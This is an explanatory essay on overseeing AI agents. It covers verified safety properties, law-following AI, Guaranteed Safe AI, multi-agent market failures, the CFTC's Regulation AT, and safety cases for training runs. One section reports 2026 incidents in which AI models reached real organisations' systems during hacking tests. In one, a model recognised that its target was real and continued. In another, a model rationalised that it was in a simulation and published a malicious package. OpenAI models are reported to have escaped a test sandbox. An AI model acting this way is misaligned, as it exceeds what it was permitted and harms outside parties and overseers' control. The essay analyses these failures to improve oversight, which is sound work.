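According to Hartline, games in which players hold private information or take several turns require stronger conditions than no swap regret. One such condition is low "profile swap regret". *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) presents a simpler, efficient algorithm that achieves it, with total regret that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

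### What a regret bound reveals about a bidder

Even a bound that prevents manipulation can reveal the agent's private values. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) that uses advertisers' bids in repeated auctions to infer what they are willing to pay. Suppose an agent wins 40% of its auctions and pays an average of 20 cents per auction, counting lost auctions as zero. A higher bid would have won 50% at an average of 30 cents, and a lower bid would have won 20% at an average of 6 cents.

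If a win is worth v dollars, the agent would have gained 0.1v − 0.10 per auction by bidding higher and 0.14 − 0.2v by bidding lower. If its designer publishes a regret bound of 1 cent per auction, neither figure can be above 0.01, so v must be between $0.65 and $1.10. A bound of 5 cents would only place v between $0.45 and $1.50, so a tighter guarantee reveals more about v. The company that runs the auctions has the data to calculate this range and could use it to set a higher minimum price.

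### What knowledge of the update rule adds

An opponent who knows that a learner is mean-based can forecast its actions. According to Deng and colleagues, he needs essentially only the total payoff of each action so far. He can calculate these totals from his own past moves and the learner's payoffs, without watching what the learner did. The learner's randomness hardly protects it, because it plays an action with a clear lead with probability close to 1. The opponent can also choose his moves to steer the totals, as in the 1,000-round example. The best way to do this was still an open problem when Deng and colleagues wrote.

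When an opponent faces a single learner with no swap regret, knowing the learner's code doesn't raise the limit on his long-run average payoff, because the guarantee already covers every strategy he could use, including those based on the code. The code may still help him early on, before the learner's regret becomes small.

The stronger guarantee makes a learner harder to manipulate, but it can also help an opponent find his best commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds he needs grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against mean-based learners.

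If the selling agent learned which slot to use by exponential weights, its regret bound would be enough in a zero-sum game, where the rival's every gain is the client's loss. But this game is not zero-sum, because the rival pays fees to brokers, and the agent has eight actions, so neither special case applies. The client should then either use an algorithm with no swap regret or keep the agent's learning rule and payoffs secret.

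## How far oversight can rest on verified properties alone

The client with a lock on her selling agent never has to ask what it will do next. It would be convenient to oversee every AI agent this way. Overseers would write down what agents must never do, check that they can't do it, and leave each agent's next move private. The case for relying on properties alone has five premises:

1. People can write the harms that matter as properties.
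2. Somebody can show that the deployed system meets those properties.
3. The assumptions behind that demonstration hold where the agent works.
4. If every agent keeps its own rules, the group of agents is safe too.
5. The overseer never needs a forecast of the agent's actions.

All five are close to true for the client's lock, but each fails for some other agents.

### Spending caps and reasonable care

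A spending cap such as "never pays out more than $200" is a simple safety property, and a filter can enforce it by keeping a running total. But suppose the agent signs up for a service that costs $20 a month for at least twelve months. After the first payment the agent is still within its cap, but the client owes another $220. She can prevent this by having the filter count the most that each contract could cost her. The filter then has to interpret contracts, which is much harder than adding up payments.

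Legal standards are harder still. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. It would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this legal arrangement and whether the whole idea is technically feasible.

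In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why the law may be a better source of rules than morality. Elected legislatures make it, its sources are well known, its prohibitions are usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. They think the case is strongest for agents that work for governments, because immunities and pardons make it hard to punish officials afterwards.

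Some laws, such as speed limits, are nearly as easy to check as a spending cap. Others require "reasonable care". A designer might try to turn this standard into a property by using a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the formula, it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $50 sensor would eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance that a delivery robot causes a $100,000 injury. The sensor would prevent $100 of expected harm, so leaving it out would be careless.

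But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe research in which human jurors gave much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. If no other delivery robot has the sensor, a jury might excuse its absence. A filter based on Hand's formula would then enforce a different standard from the one the robot's owner will face in court.

Language models shared the jurors' tendency, which suggests that an agent could use a model to predict what a court would decide. Models are improving at legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Predicted verdicts can be wrong, so the overseer of an agent that relies on them has a measured error rate rather than a proof. Judicial opinions are also imperfect training material, because judges often leave out part of their reasoning.

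Another proposal from the workshop does not require predicting verdicts. An AI system would count as unreasonable if it injured people more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. This is a hyperproperty, because no single delivery can show whether a delivery robot meets the standard. If the overall rate is one injury per 10,000 deliveries, an overseer needs about 30,000 deliveries without an injury to conclude with 95% confidence that the robot does better. The standard also shifts over time, so a robot that hasn't changed may become unreasonable when other robots become safer.

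Designers can instead choose a rule that is stricter than the law but easier to check, such as "never exceeds walking pace within five metres of a pedestrian". This protects against one kind of accident, but it doesn't guarantee reasonable care, because a robot that follows the rule can still park across a wheelchair ramp.

Perfect obedience may not be desirable. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and strict automated compliance could give a rarely enforced rule more force than lawmakers intended. A designer therefore has to decide how strictly the agent obeys, and whether it follows a law's wording or its purpose. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any power. This is feasible for a list of banned acts, but whether an agent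 will take reasonable care can only be verified statistically.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Even a well-written property is useful only if somebody can show that the deployed system meets it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) present the most ambitious plan for showing this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing cannot support strong enough guarantees for powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

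Their plan has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model lets the verifier reach conclusions about outcomes as well as outputs. For example, if the exchange sometimes executes an order twice in the world model, the verifier can show that the selling program's flag doesn't guarantee a single sale.

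Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models, specifications and verifiers. The lowest level for the world model is having none, and higher levels include a trained simulator that nobody can interpret and a causal model that human experts have fully checked. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of everything people want. The verifier has eleven levels, and they ask for one of the top three. These range from a search where the overseer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour is not yet covered to a proof short enough for people to read.

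The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. An agent that advises patients or negotiates contracts affects the world through other people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead having the model list everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This makes the guarantee more robust but the system less useful, as with the test drone that had to keep clear of every manoeuvre another drone might make.

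They also suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the client's model of the exchange has at most one chance in a thousand of being wrong on any trading day. Over a year of 250 trading days, her proof guarantees safety with probability at least 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. The calculation is valid, but someone still has to find the right value of ε.

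A third reply is that an AI system can carry out dangerous, complicated plans only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so adequate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a model good enough to find one route to a goal may not be good enough to rule out every route to disaster. People may also be unable to inspect the system's own model.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model means writing those assumptions down where a regulator or the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to build one even when the resulting guarantee is weak.

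Writing the specification is also difficult. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer can substitute something easier to measure, such as user complaints. But a capable system may reduce complaints without reducing harm, for instance by giving flattering advice.

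Proofs also take a lot of skilled work, even for simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will do most of this work. The overseer wouldn't have to trust those systems, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, however hard it was to find.

The results available by 2026 achieve only the more modest parts of this plan. In the 2025 verification competition, most proofs still covered single decisions by a neural network. Filters such as FORGE give firmer guarantees about language-model agents, but their world models contain little more than what each tool call does. Dalrymple and colleagues expected narrow successes to be useful in their own right. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that provably rejects anyone without the right credentials. These guarantees still depend on the hardware,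 and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the machines' physical properties.

### Assumptions that failed in 2026

A valid proof can fail to protect anyone if one of its assumptions is false. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The model's instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

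In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The safety argument for such tests is the same as for the client's lock. If the model can't reach any real system, it can't harm one, whatever it decides to attack. The argument is valid, but its premise was false because the model could reach real systems.

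A small sample of the records probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved, or about one in 23,500. Reading 1,000 runs at random would have given only about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest took place in April. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

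Engineers often guard against a failed assumption by adding a second safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, in which two safeguards that fail independently, each at most once in 100 uses, both fail at most once in 10,000 uses. But two companies that share a misunderstanding aren't independent safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the tests as they ran.

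The models' own judgement was not a reliable safeguard either. In all four runs of the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

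An agent can also make a true assumption false. Anthropic contrasts its own case with one that OpenAI disclosed nine days earlier, in which several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking the network before the test might not have revealed that flaw. People can undermine an assumption too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's million safe miles become weaker evidence if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

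Overseers can treat some assumptions as properties and keep checking them. Before each test, a simple program could try to reach the internet from the model's machine and cancel the test if it succeeded. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If Anthropic had needed to renew approval daily, and the check had tried the right connection, the fault could have lasted one day instead of months.

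This works only for assumptions that somebody has thought of. Shutting down a car on the road may be dangerous, so the designers need a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. The backup should depend on fewer assumptions than the main system, or the same unexpected event may disable both.

### Rule-keeping agents in a group

Rules for individual agents protect the group when the total harm is the sum of the harm each agent does. If a company caps each of its 50 shopping agents at $200, they can't spend more than $10,000 in total. But some harms come from how the agents react to one another.

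Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each has a rule, meant to limit one client's losses, that makes it sell if the price falls too far. The first sells after a fall of 5%, the second after 6%, and so on up to 14%. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. A fall of 5% therefore triggers all ten sales in turn, and the price ends up 15% lower even though every fund kept its rule.

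Something similar contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many American shares and related products collapsed and recovered extremely quickly. The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded that interactions between automated trading programs can quickly drain a market of willing buyers and sellers. A commissioner's statement in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) quotes this finding.

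Pricing algorithms show that rules for individual sellers may also fail to protect customers. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. In each round, one customer buys from the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. Prices are in whole dollars, and the customer will pay up to $10. If the sellers compete, the price should fall to $2 or less, because at any higher price each would gain by charging a dollar less than the other.

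A regulator might try to protect customers by requiring that a seller's algorithm never charge more than its cheapest competitor. Two sellers can follow this rule in every round and still keep prices high. Suppose both algorithms start at $10 and immediately match any price cut. A seller who cuts its price to $9 still makes only half the sales, now at a lower price, so neither has a reason to cut and the price stays at $10.

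The regulator could instead require low regret, meaning that no fixed price would have earned a seller much more against the prices its competitor actually charged. The matching algorithms fail this test because each earns an average of $5 a round, while a fixed price of $9 would have earned $9 a round. But two algorithms pass it if they both charge $10, then $6, then $4, and repeat this cycle in step. Over three rounds, each earns a total of $5 + $3 + $2 = $10 on average. The table shows what a seller would have earned from the best fixed prices.

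| Fixed price | When the competitor charges $10 | When it charges $6 | When it charges $4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $9 | 0 | 0 | $9 |
| $6 | $6 | $3 | 0 | $9 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | 0 | $10 |
| $4 | $4 | $4 | $2 | $10 |
| $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 | $9 |

No fixed price earns more than $10, so both sellers have zero regret. Their customers pay an average of $6.67, more than three times the competitive price.

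A stricter rule, that each seller have no swap regret, would catch this pair. If one seller had charged $9 whenever it charged $10, $5 whenever it charged $6, and $3 whenever it charged $4, it would have earned $17 instead of $10. Both sellers therefore have high swap regret. The regulator can still check one seller at a time, but must first work out how the rule affects the whole market. The rule also doesn't prevent every group effect. In Collina and colleagues' example, a marketplace's owner could still manipulate several sellers together even though none of them had swap regret.

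Another solution is to filter the agents' actions at the point where they all interact. A stock or futures exchange receives every trader's orders, so it can stop trading when prices fall too fast, even if every trader is keeping its own rules. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) notes that American futures exchanges must already have controls that can pause or halt trading. High prices are harder to filter, because the marketplace would have to decide what a fair price is, and it may profit from high prices.

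### When an overseer needs a forecast

Some actions, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, are irreversible. If a rule forbids them, a filter can block them without predicting what the agent will do next. If a rule requires a person's approval, the filter can hold the request until that person answers, and a ten-minute delay is usually acceptable for an action such as a payment.

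A car that has to brake or swerve can't wait for a person to start paying attention. If its designers want a person to make that decision, they need to know in advance that it is coming. Otherwise, they can leave it to an automatic backup. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car checks conditions against its world model and starts the backup early if the two are about to stop matching. This still requires a forecast, although it may be of the weather or the road rather than the car's next action.

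The overseer often needs to know only that a certain kind of action is likely soon. Suppose an agent asks to do something irreversible in 10 of every 1,000 hours. A warning system predicts 9 of these requests an hour ahead, but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other hours. That makes about 59 warnings, of which 9 are correct. This is accurate enough for deciding when a supervisor should be at her desk, since most false alarms take up only an hour of her time. But the system can't replace the filter, because one request in ten would arrive without warning.

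Agents that work together may need to predict each other more precisely than verified properties allow. For example, two delivery robots that are proven never to collide will stop when they meet in a narrow corridor. Each can pass on the left or the right, but neither knows which side the other will choose. If both pick sides at random, each attempt has a 50% chance of leaving them in each other's way. Every failed attempt delays their deliveries, even though both robots are keeping their safety rule.

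A second rule, "always pass on the right", solves the problem by removing the choice of which side to take. The robots could also signal before they turn, as drivers do. Both solutions work when nobody can take advantage of knowing what a robot will do. On a street, an impatient driver can use that knowledge to cut in front of a robotaxi.

Suppose the client's back office also has to prepare, because it must process the block sale as soon as it happens. The office already knows from the mandate that there will be exactly one sale, in one of slots 2 to 7. If the staff need an hour's notice, the client can make the notice itself a rule. Her lock would accept an order only if the agent had announced it one slot earlier. The agent would then have to commit itself in advance, so nobody would need to predict when it will sell.

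But anyone who reads the notice then knows the agent's next move. If the rival bribes somebody in the back office to see the notice, he earns 80. If the notice is vaguer, such as "in one of the next two slots", he still earns 1/2 × 80 − 1/2 × 14 = 33 on average. He breaks even when his chance of guessing correctly is about 15%, so the notice would have to cover at least seven slots to keep him out of the market, and the agent has only six.

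Other notices are safer. The client could tell the office how many people the sale will need and which bank has to be available, without mentioning the time. An overseer who needs a forecast should ask what she will do with it. If she only has to arrange for a supervisor or a backup, it may be enough to forecast what kind of action is coming, and that forecast may be of little use to an adversary.

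### Regulation AT and the traders' source code

The CFTC, which oversees American futures markets, had to choose between checking what automated traders do and seeing how they decide. It was concerned about automated trading partly because of the 2010 crash and partly because Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a coding error. In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) describes as a set of measures to make such trading safer and sounder.

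The proposal required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange to check orders before they reached the market. It also required firms to keep their source code and show it to CFTC staff on request, as JD Supra explains. It didn't require the regulator to approve or test firms' algorithms in advance, an omission that Giancarlo (2016) welcomed in *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*.

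The two demands would have given the CFTC different kinds of knowledge. A check on orders can reject an order that is too large without anyone knowing why the program sent it. Source code shows the program's policy, which could help a reader explain a past failure and forecast trades if the reader has the same market data as the program.

Traders objected mainly to the second demand. According to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), the code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset. At the time, the CFTC could obtain it only with a subpoena, which a firm can challenge. Harts, writing for a lobby group in *A "Source" of Serious Concern*, feared that the code would leak. His fear was reasonable. He pointed out that thieves had taken secret documents even from the National Security Agency, and that the CFTC wanted permission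 to show the code to outside consultants.

In November 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff could obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have to vote on either. The chairman, Timothy Massad, said this was stricter than the usual practice for records that firms have to keep, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*. Giancarlo (2016) still argued, in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, that the code requirement undid any public good the rule might achieve. In *CFTC source code proposal raises grave concerns* (2016), FIA, the futures industry's trade association, supported stronger risk controls but also opposed this much access to code.

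A lesser-known part of the compromise dealt with firms that used another company's trading software. WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016) explains that such a firm could comply by getting a certificate from the supplier and checking that it was accurate. The regulator would have relied on somebody who could see the code to confirm that the software met the requirements. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm this with less trust, if anyone could produce one for software this complex.

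The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020, by three votes to two, and said it would not force firms to hand over code without a subpoena. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, also objected to the detailed list of risk controls, which dated from 2015 and would not have changed with the markets. In December 2020, the CFTC adopted a shorter rule by four votes to one, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must also check all electronic orders before trading and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

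An exchange complies if its rules and checks are "reasonably designed" for this purpose. The CFTC therefore avoided the fight over source code but faced the same difficulty as the designers of law-following AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the principles too imprecise to enforce. Even an advisory subcommittee that supported the rule found part of the definition of a market disruption "amorphous", because it is hard to say in advance whether a halt in trading is disruptive. The CFTC answered that flexible terms could keep up with technology and that it had enforced broad principles before, for example against the Options Clearing Corporation in 2019.

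Commissioner Rostin Behnam objected more concretely, arguing that the CFTC could have prevented an episode in autumn 2019 by requiring limits in advance. Activity in one futures market had reportedly generated ten times the usual volume of data, and the exchange raised its penalties for sending too many messages and began cutting off repeat offenders. A cap on messages per second is a simple safety property that an exchange can enforce without reading any code. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, Behnam complained that the final rule differed from the draft by a single word. Berkovitz (2020) voted for the rule, describing it as a limited, incremental step in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*.

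The CFTC seems to have been right to give up access to source code. A filter at the exchange covers every program, including those that no regulator would have time to read, and regulators can still subpoena the code after a crash. But the CFTC could have given up that access and still set precise limits. Regulation AT never took effect, so nobody can say whether its longer list of controls would have prevented more disruptions.

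### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies face a similar choice about how much to specify in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it was also tightening network access and permissions after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. The following month, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs.

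A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For a training run, the main claim might be that no model can damage anything outside the company's network. The supporting claims might be that the network has no route to the internet and that a monitor will stop any attempt to open one. To check the first supporting claim, a reviewer could ask for a log of failed connection attempts. Asking for such a log might have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

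Some safety arguments quickly become outdated while a model is still being trained. Each update changes the model's policy, so a proof about one version may not apply to a later one. An argument that the model lacks the skill to do harm can become outdated too, because training is meant to improve its skills. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI, cites a template for such an "inability" argument about cyberattacks.

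An argument about the network stays valid for longer, since a filter works whatever the model's policy is. But it fails if the model becomes able to break through the filter, as OpenAI's models did with their test environment in July. A safety case should therefore state how skilled the model may become before somebody has to review the argument. The company then has to forecast the model's abilities, even if it doesn't have to predict individual actions.

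A safety case, like the CFTC's principles, lets the organisation that knows the system best decide how to make it safe. But futures exchanges check other firms' orders, and the CFTC can punish them if their checks are unreasonable, whereas a company that writes and approves the safety case for its own training run is checking itself. Outside reviewers could correct for this, but they would need to see how the company isolates and monitors its models, and those details would also help an intruder.
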